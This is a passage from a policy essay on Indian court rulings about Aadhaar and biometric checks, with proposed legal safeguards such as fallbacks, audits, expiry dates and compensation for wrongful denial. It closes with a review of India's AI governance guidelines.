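Courts can also widen the use of Aadhaar without requiring anyone to have it. In January 2026 the Supreme Court considered the Election Commission's revision of the voter rolls, in which Aadhaar was one of several documents people could show. The petitioner, Ashwini Upadhyay, argued that Aadhaar was unreliable because private centres helped to issue it. *SC clarifies Aadhaar can be used for Voter Verification, not citizenship* (2026) reports that the judges rejected this argument, noting that a private company also handles passport applications. They accepted Aadhaar as evidence of identity, but not of citizenship.

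Accepting Aadhaar helps voters who have no passport, and those without Aadhaar can still use another document on the list. Requiring a face check for attendance has the opposite effect because it removes the alternatives. The rules for voter rolls could still change. In June the court asked the government and the Election Commission to respond to a petition seeking to limit the use of Aadhaar for registering voters and proving age.

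In May 2026 the Delhi High Court ordered jails to use apps that scan Aadhaar QR codes, so that prisoners granted bail could leave sooner, Bar & Bench reports. This check doesn't require a fingerprint scan, and the person being checked may benefit from it.

The Bombay High Court extended Aadhaar's purpose in a different way that August. Maharashtra wanted information from UIDAI to investigate illegal immigration, and UIDAI cited the Aadhaar Act's limits on disclosure. Bar & Bench reports that the court used an exception that allows a High Court judge to order disclosure. Investigators could now use information that residents had given to get an identity number, without the residents having to do anything new.

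### What explains the pattern?

| Ruling | Measure | What the court did | Time since the measure began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi High Court, September 2023 | Aadhaar number for reserved school places | Kept it suspended until a full hearing | 14 months |
| Supreme Court, October 2025 (Rout) | Biometric attendance at an accounts office | Allowed it | 12 years |
| Supreme Court, November 2025 | Biometric checks for all GST registrations | Refused to impose them | Not yet in force |
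| Patna High Court, January 2026 | Face and location attendance for medical teachers | Allowed it | 9 months |
| Supreme Court, January 2026 | Aadhaar as one document for voters | Accepted it alongside other documents | – |
| Bombay High Court, May 2026 | Correction of mismatched Aadhaar biometrics | Ordered a route to a new number | – |
| Delhi High Court, September 2026 | Biometric checks for all GST registrations | Imposed them for the time being | Previously for risky cases only |
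| Delhi High Court, October 2026 | Aadhaar attendance for prosecutors | Suspended it until a full hearing | Days |

Eight rulings are too few to prove a theory, and three of them are interim. They can still count against some explanations.

Delay helps whoever runs the system. During the 12 years of the Rout case, the employees stopped objecting. In Patna, Chaudhuri noted that medical colleges across the country were already using biometric attendance. By contrast, the prosecutors obtained their stay within days of the final order. But acting early does not guarantee a stay. The Delhi High Court does not appear to have suspended the cooking gas rule, although one petition was before it when the rule took effect. Other challenges remain undecided. In May 2026 the Supreme Court told a petitioner that her case against biometric attendance in law colleges was "still pending", according to Bar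 & Bench's *Supreme Court stays Delhi HC direction allowing law students with low attendance*.

The prosecutors may have succeeded because they could point to another record of their attendance, kept by the courts themselves. Chaudhuri said the doctors had failed to point to an alternative record. Without Mahajan's full reasons, this remains a guess, but it may explain the prosecutors' success better than the idea that judges protect people like themselves. Prosecutors and professors won stays while schoolteachers in Tamil Nadu lost, but senior doctors lost as well, and a father seeking a school place reserved for disadvantaged children won.

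Who sues affects which questions reach a judge. Salaried professionals brought the attendance cases, and some had an association to pay for lawyers. None of the eight rulings concerns a household that lost its grain or a worker whose face did not match at a worksite, though these people have the most at stake. As a result, courts have recently spent more time on attendance checks for doctors than on identity checks for mothers seeking food.

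The demand for proof of harm fits the results fairly well. The five-year-old could not enter a lottery, the twins had no working number, and Neha had lost money. The doctors feared what might happen to their data, and Chaudhuri wanted an actual violation. This standard tends to favour biometric checks, because a victim of fraud can produce a bank statement, while someone worried about surveillance usually can't show who has looked at a record. People shut out by failed checks should be able to prove their loss, but they are rarely counted in official data.

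Deference to the government explains both the Patna ruling and the Supreme Court's refusal to order GST checks. It doesn't explain why the Delhi High Court overrode officials' choice to check only risky applicants, unless the minister's promise to Parliament counts as the policy to defer to. Judges also didn't defer on the school admission rule, where the Supreme Court had already ruled on that exact use and the government had little room to argue. Where the 2018 judgment gave only general principles, as with attendance, judges could cite them and still uphold the requirement.

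Even a clear ruling may not last without enforcement. The Supreme Court's interim orders before 2018 did not stop officials from asking for Aadhaar, and its APAAR order of July 2026 carries no penalty. The prosecutors' association won a hearing in August but had to return to court in October. An order that imposes a biometric check is easier to carry out than an order against one. Tax officials can program the registration website to reject any application without the check, but ending a requirement in schools and government departments depends on thousands of clerks and department heads, and a parent has to go back to court if a clerk ignores the order.

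## What rules would keep an optional AI system optional?

Rules that bind officials before a system spreads could spare people from suing afterwards. Lawyers, researchers and governments have proposed several: a statute before deployment, purposes fixed in law, a fallback that takes no more time or money, published failure and refusal rates, an independent audit before a pilot grows, an expiry date, and compensation for wrongful denial. Officials can evade all of these rules, though some are harder to evade.

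### Measuring the cost of refusal

Several of these rules depend on knowing what people lose by declining the biometric check. An auditor could measure this by recruiting real cardholders, sending them to the same counter on the same day, and telling a random half to decline the check. For each group, the auditor would record the time taken, the costs (including any lost subsidy) and the share of trips on which people get the service.

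Suppose a trip takes a person t hours and costs p rupees, an hour of their time is worth w rupees, and a share s of trips succeed. Someone who keeps trying then spends an average of (wt + p) / s rupees in time and money for each success.

A labourer who collects rations might earn Rs 400 for an eight-hour day, or Rs 50 an hour. The figures below are hypothetical because nobody appears to have published real ones for people who refuse.

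| Choice | Time per trip | Fares | Success rate | Cost per successful trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the check | 1 hour | None | 95% | Rs 53 |
| Refuse, with a fallback at a distant office | 5 hours | Rs 40 | 60% | Rs 483 |
| Refuse, with a fallback at the same shop | 1 hour 10 minutes | None | 95% | Rs 61 |

If people who refuse have to go to the distant office, refusing costs them Rs 431 more than accepting, which is over a day's wage. Moving the fallback to the shop reduces the difference to about Rs 9.

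The group that accepts must include people whose check then fails, or the biometric route will look better than it is. The auditor should also report success rates separately, because the formula assumes that everyone gets through eventually, but a dealer may turn some people away every time. With 400 people in each group and success rates near 90 percent, a gap of more than about four percentage points is unlikely to be chance. Narrowing that margin to two points would take about 1,700 people in each group.

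Parliament would still have to decide how large a gap to allow. It could set the limit as a share of a day's wage, so that the rule protects a labourer as well as a salaried worker.

### A statute before deployment

*From Protests to Chai, Facial Recognition is Creeping up on us* (Marda, 2020) reports that the home ministry cited a 2009 Cabinet note as the legal basis for the planned national police face recognition system. Marda objects that such a note records procedure and is not a law. Under a statute-first rule, no one could switch on a system until Parliament had passed an Act naming the system, its operator and the people who must use it.

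Anyone can check compliance by comparing the date of the Act with the date of first use. Aadhaar would have failed that check for its first five and a half years, and Digi Yatra and the nutrition programme's face checks would fail it today.

Governments can satisfy the rule with a law passed through a flawed process. India passed the Aadhaar Act as a money bill, which left the upper house with no real vote. Kenya similarly created a national biometric ID system, later known as Huduma Namba, in 2018 through a bill that amended many laws at once. Three judges later nullified that law and others because the National Assembly had passed them without involving the Senate, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Mucheru* (2021). The government appealed.

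A statute can also openly make enrolment compulsory. Jamaica's National Identification and Registration Act of 2017 required every citizen and resident to enrol and made it a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse. It also required public bodies to demand the new number or card. Julian Robinson, an opposition MP who supported having a national ID, challenged the Act before it came into force. In April 2019 three judges unanimously struck down the entire Act, Jamaicans for Justice reports.

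In the Supreme Court of Jamaica's *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), both sides relied on India's 2018 Aadhaar judgment. Chief Justice Bryan Sykes compared Jamaica's Act with the Indian majority's safeguards. He found that the Act had no alternative for people without a number, no provision for failed matches and no audit of the authority running the database. He preferred the Indian dissent on independent oversight. Live Law's *The Afterlife Of The Aadhaar Dissent* explains that another judge, David Batts, also followed the dissent in faulting the state for not showing that less intrusive means would fail. Batts thought people should be able to choose among reasonable ways of proving who they are.

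The ruling does not show that Jamaican judges would have struck down Aadhaar, which carries no criminal penalty for not enrolling. Sykes called Aadhaar voluntary and said it had fallbacks for when fingerprint checks failed. The Indian judgment included those fallbacks, but people at ration shops often could not get them.

### Purposes fixed in law

Jamaica's Act let companies use the database only for "verification". Sykes replied that the real question was "verification for what purpose?" A useful clause would state which service the check is for, which body may ask for it, and whether people can refuse. Adding a service or a body, or making the check compulsory, would then take a new Act.

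A clause limiting each system to the purpose written in its law would have stopped Delhi Police from using software for finding missing children against protesters without going back to Parliament. Officials can get round such a clause by writing the purpose broadly. For example, "ease of living", which the government made a sufficient reason for Aadhaar authentication in 2025, covers almost anything.

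Verifying compliance requires a record of what each identity check was for. UIDAI deliberately does not keep one, and doing so would create the central file that its design avoids. The organisations that request checks could instead publish monthly totals by purpose, without names.

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned live police face searches in public places except to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. Even then, national law must allow the search, it must target specific people, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it beforehand. Under these rules, Delhi Police could have searched for missing children but could not have compared a whole protest crowd with their general database of people with police records.

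Police in Europe can still record a crowd and search the footage later under looser rules, and the EU's AI Act does not apply to national security. Its list of high-risk biometric systems leaves out one-to-one checks that only confirm a claimed identity. The list would therefore not have covered fingerprint checks at India's ration shops, although more Indians have probably lost a service because of those checks than because of police cameras.

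### A fallback at the same counter

The agency that provides a service is best placed to offer a fallback, which should be open to people who refuse the biometric check as well as to people whose check fails. Andhra Pradesh showed that this can work when it paid workers without smartcards from a paper list. A rule that the fallback must cost the same as the biometric option would have blocked the cooking gas penalty, and a rule that it must take the same time would have exposed the shortage of regular lanes at Delhi airport.

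Officials can evade the duty to offer a manual alternative without formally breaking it. They can, for example, open only one slow lane, fail to mention the alternative, or offer it only to people who have already applied for Aadhaar. Compliance should therefore be judged by what happens to people who refuse, not by whether a manual procedure exists on paper.

European regulators have examined airport face recognition from a different angle. France's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, whether such systems could comply with European law. The European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) compares four ways of storing passengers' face templates, which Balajawahar (2024) summarises:

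1. On the passenger's own device.
2. In an airport database, with an encryption key that the passenger holds.
3. In an airport database under the operator's control.
4. In a cloud service under the airline's control.

According to Passenger Terminal Today, the board found that only the first two could comply, and that airports should process only the faces of passengers who actively enrol and consent. Digi Yatra stores its credential on the phone, but the airport also holds face data until 24 hours after the flight leaves, so it probably falls between the designs the board accepted and those it rejected. Enrolling passengers at the terminal door without asking them would clearly not comply.

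PPC Land points out that the board did not examine whether passengers' consent is valid. A passenger could have full control over their template and still face a half-hour queue for declining to use it, so an optional system needs rules on passenger lanes as well as template storage.

### Published failure and refusal rates

The ministry in charge would publish, for each site and month, how many people passed the check, failed it, refused it, used a fallback or left without what they came for. India's exam board has shown that this is practical, since schools already enter "refused" or "not generated" for students without an APAAR number.

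The rules should above all stop staff from raising the success rate by deleting people who fail. Suppose a district has 1,000 women on its nutrition list and 950 pass the face check, a rate of 95 percent. If staff remove 40 of the 50 who failed, the rate rises to 99 percent although nobody else has been fed. Calculating the rate from everyone on the list at the start of the year prevents this. In the nutrition programme, it would have separated the effect of better matching on the reported 97.87 percent from the effect of a shorter list.

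Refusal figures carry a risk, because a district officer may treat every refusal as a target. Publishing totals without names would help, as would sample surveys by people who do not report to the ministry.

### An audit before the pilot grows

India's nutrition ministry began testing face recognition in August 2024, offered it nationwide that December and made it compulsory the following July. An audit rule would have barred both later steps until an independent body had published the pilot's failure rates and examined who was failing. The same rule would have required Delhi Police to test their software on adults before using it at rallies.

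Kenya has had a version of this rule since November 2019. Section 31 of its Data Protection Act requires an assessment before any high-risk use of personal data. The assessment must describe the system and its purpose, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify risks to people's rights, and set out measures to address those risks.

Kenya's government had collected residents' biometrics in March 2019, before the Act existed, and announced the new ID card in November 2020 without an assessment. The data commissioner argued that the duty to carry out an assessment did not apply to data already collected. Justice Jairus Ngaah disagreed in October 2021, reasoning that the constitution had imposed a duty to protect privacy before the Act existed. He quashed the decision to issue the cards and ordered an assessment before any further processing, according to the High Court of Kenya.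 India's Supreme Court, by contrast, let Aadhaar enrolment continue in 2015 after the attorney general stressed how many people had already enrolled.

Even after the Kenyan ruling, the government went ahead with its replacement scheme, Maisha Namba, again without an assessment, and the High Court halted it in 2023, as Biometric Update's *History repeats with Kenyan High Court blocking Maisha Namba* recounts. The rule still gave campaigners something definite to sue over. A judge can check whether an assessment exists much faster than they can decide whether a system is proportionate.

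A weakness of Kenya's law is that the organisation wanting to use the data writes the assessment itself. India could give the assessment to its national auditor, which reports to Parliament and has already audited UIDAI. That audit reached Parliament more than 11 years after UIDAI issued the first number, so the law would have to tie the audit to the expansion. A ministry might still evade this rule by calling a nationwide system a pilot, unless the law also limited how many people a pilot could cover.

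### An expiry date

Parliament could make each requirement lapse after, say, three years unless members vote to renew it. Legislatures often do this with emergency powers. The cooking gas rule is a good candidate, since the pressure to authenticate grew during the 2026 supply crisis. Once supplies recovered, an expiry date would force the petroleum ministry to show how much diversion the check had prevented.

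Compliance is simple to verify by checking whether the shop still demands a fingerprint after the deadline. But renewal can easily become a formality. After three years, a department may have dismissed the clerks who ran the manual system, and Parliament will then hear that ending the biometric system would stop everyone's rations. The law would therefore have to keep the manual system running throughout and require ministers to publish failure and refusal figures before the vote on renewal.

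### Compensation for wrongful denial

Someone entitled to food needs it that day, so the best remedy is to hand it over and investigate afterwards. Compensation matters when the food is not handed over. India's food security law provides for an allowance when the state fails to supply grain, but the new rural jobs law provides no payment for a day's work that the attendance app failed to record.

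The payment must be larger when fewer people claim it, or it won't affect how officials behave. If a family's monthly grain is worth Rs 750 and one in ten denied families files a claim, the state would have to pay Rs 7,500 per claim to bear the full cost of its mistakes. Sykes similarly warned that companies might treat Jamaica's maximum fine of 500,000 Jamaican dollars as a cost of doing business. Automatic payment would solve the problem of low claims, with each failed check triggering a payment unless the shop records that the person received the benefit another way.

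Jharkhand's reforms cut off an estimated 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries at some point. If the state had owed each of them a flat Rs 500, the total would have been Rs 750 million to Rs 1 billion, enough to draw questions from its finance department. The obvious way for officials to avoid paying is to leave denials unrecorded. A device that prints a slip after every failed check would give people proof, but it would not help them if officials had already cancelled their cards.

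### What India's AI guidelines ask for

In November 2025, the government published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, drafted by a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at IIT Madras (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The committee sets out seven principles, including "Innovation over Restraint". It holds up Aadhaar as a model and wants AI built into India's digital public infrastructure. It asks companies to follow existing laws, adopt voluntary standards, handle complaints promptly and publish reports on risk.

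| Safeguard | What the guidelines say |
|---|---|
| Statute before deployment | India needs no separate AI law "at this stage", though it may amend existing ones |
| Fixed purposes | Data protection law applies, but limits on purpose may not suit modern AI |
| Equal fallback | No such duty, although people should be able to override AI at critical points where appropriate |
| Published failure and refusal rates | Transparency reports on risk, with sensitive ones going to regulators in confidence |
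| Audit before growth | Voluntary audits, and no mandatory approvals unless necessary |
| Expiry date | Periodic review of the rules, but not of each system |
| Compensation | Complaint channels and liability that varies with risk, but no fixed payment |

The most promising proposal is a national database of AI incidents where people could report harm. A mother whose face check failed could report that she had lost her rations. The database would be less useful to an air passenger who could not find a regular lane, because the software worked as intended.

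The committee argues that voluntary rules can adapt quickly and provide evidence for binding ones later. This argument is sensible for a company experimenting with a new product, but weaker for a welfare ministry, which has no competitors and already has years of evidence about failed checks.

The government has since moved towards legislation. In December 2025, the Press Information Bureau (2025) said that the guidelines did not allow unrestricted use of high-risk AI and that sectoral regulators would enforce the law. In welfare, however, the ministry that sets the rules often also runs the system. Two months later, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) acknowledged that voluntary frameworks "lack legal enforceability" and that users often have no effective way to complain.

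In April 2026, a new official group was preparing to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including chatbot developers (Aryan, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, 2026). In July, the IT ministry's top civil servant said India might need a dedicated AI law (Kumar, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*, 2026). By late October, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, was saying that AI's risks now warranted one (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026).

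On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days, with a "human-first" approach and a key role for industry in regulation (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026). The paper was still late on 6 December, and the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The telecom regulator published its own draft AI guidelines for phone networks on 30 October (discussed in Rai, *TRAI & AI*, 2026).

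For the systems in the Indian cases, the most important choice is whether the law will bind the government. Pattanaik (2026) argues in *From Guidelines to Law* that the law should hold the state to the same standard as business. A law that applied only to AI companies would not cover the nutrition ministry's face checks or the Delhi Police cameras.

### The case against these rules

When a ministry runs two systems, the older one costs more per person as fewer people use it. A clerk who earns Rs 20,000 a month costs Rs 20 per person when serving 1,000 people who refuse the check, but Rs 400 when serving 50. Having the same clerk also serve people who accept the check avoids much of this expense, but the ministry then saves less on staff than it may have promised when it introduced the system.

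A more serious objection is that people making false claims will switch to whichever route has the weakest checks. If a scheme had 100,000 claimants and biometric checks blocked all 2,000 false ones, those 2,000 would move to the fallback, where they would join 5,000 honest people who had refused or failed the check. The government would then have paid for scanners without stopping any fraud.

But about 29 percent of the people using the fallback are now false claimants, compared with 2 percent of the whole scheme, so inspectors can focus on that group. If they visit a random fifth of the 7,000, they should find about 400 false claims in 1,400 visits. But they would also visit about 1,000 honest people, some of whom refused the check because they wanted more privacy. Andhra Pradesh's experience suggests that not all fraud moves to the fallback, since wage leakage fell sharply there while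 the paper list stayed open.

Some requirements should apply to everyone. If applicants for a GST registration could decline the biometric check, a thief using stolen documents to register in someone else's name would decline it. The government should therefore stop calling this check optional, ask Parliament to make it compulsory and defend its necessity in public. People who cannot give a fingerprint would still need another way to register, such as an in-person interview. The same reasoning supports a one-time search for duplicates when people join a welfare scheme, but it is much weaker for scanning them every month.

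### AI systems that are not biometric

The measure of optionality works for any AI system that replaces a person at a counter. If a welfare office introduces a chatbot and later closes its help desk, an auditor can compare how long people take to get an answer, what they pay, and how many succeed, with and without the chatbot. Equal fallbacks, refusal counts and expiry dates also work for AI systems with few changes. The guidelines' plan to build AI into digital public infrastructure adds another risk, because an optional assistant that accepts only an Aadhaar login would exclude the people Aadhaar already excludes.

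Rules on failure rates are harder to carry over from biometrics to AI systems. A fingerprint check has a right answer, because the person either is or is not the cardholder, but software that ranks applicants by need may not have an agreed one. An auditor would have to compare the software's decisions with those of trained staff and examine the cases where they differ. The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, but excludes simple identity checks from its biometric category.

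A right to refuse an AI system is useless to people who do not know it is being used, so the agency would have to tell them beforehand. Someone at a ration shop can see the scanner, but a family whose application a program has scored may only receive a letter. Suppliers can also update an AI model without changing anything the public sees, so major updates would need fresh tests in addition to an audit before the pilot expands.

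Other features of the Indian cases are specific to biometrics. Nobody can replace a leaked fingerprint, so fingerprints need stricter storage rules than most chatbot records, although a conversation about illness or debt can be just as private. The strongest argument for universal biometric enrolment is that it exposes people who register twice. That argument does not apply to a chatbot or a translation tool, so a government would need another reason to make those compulsory.
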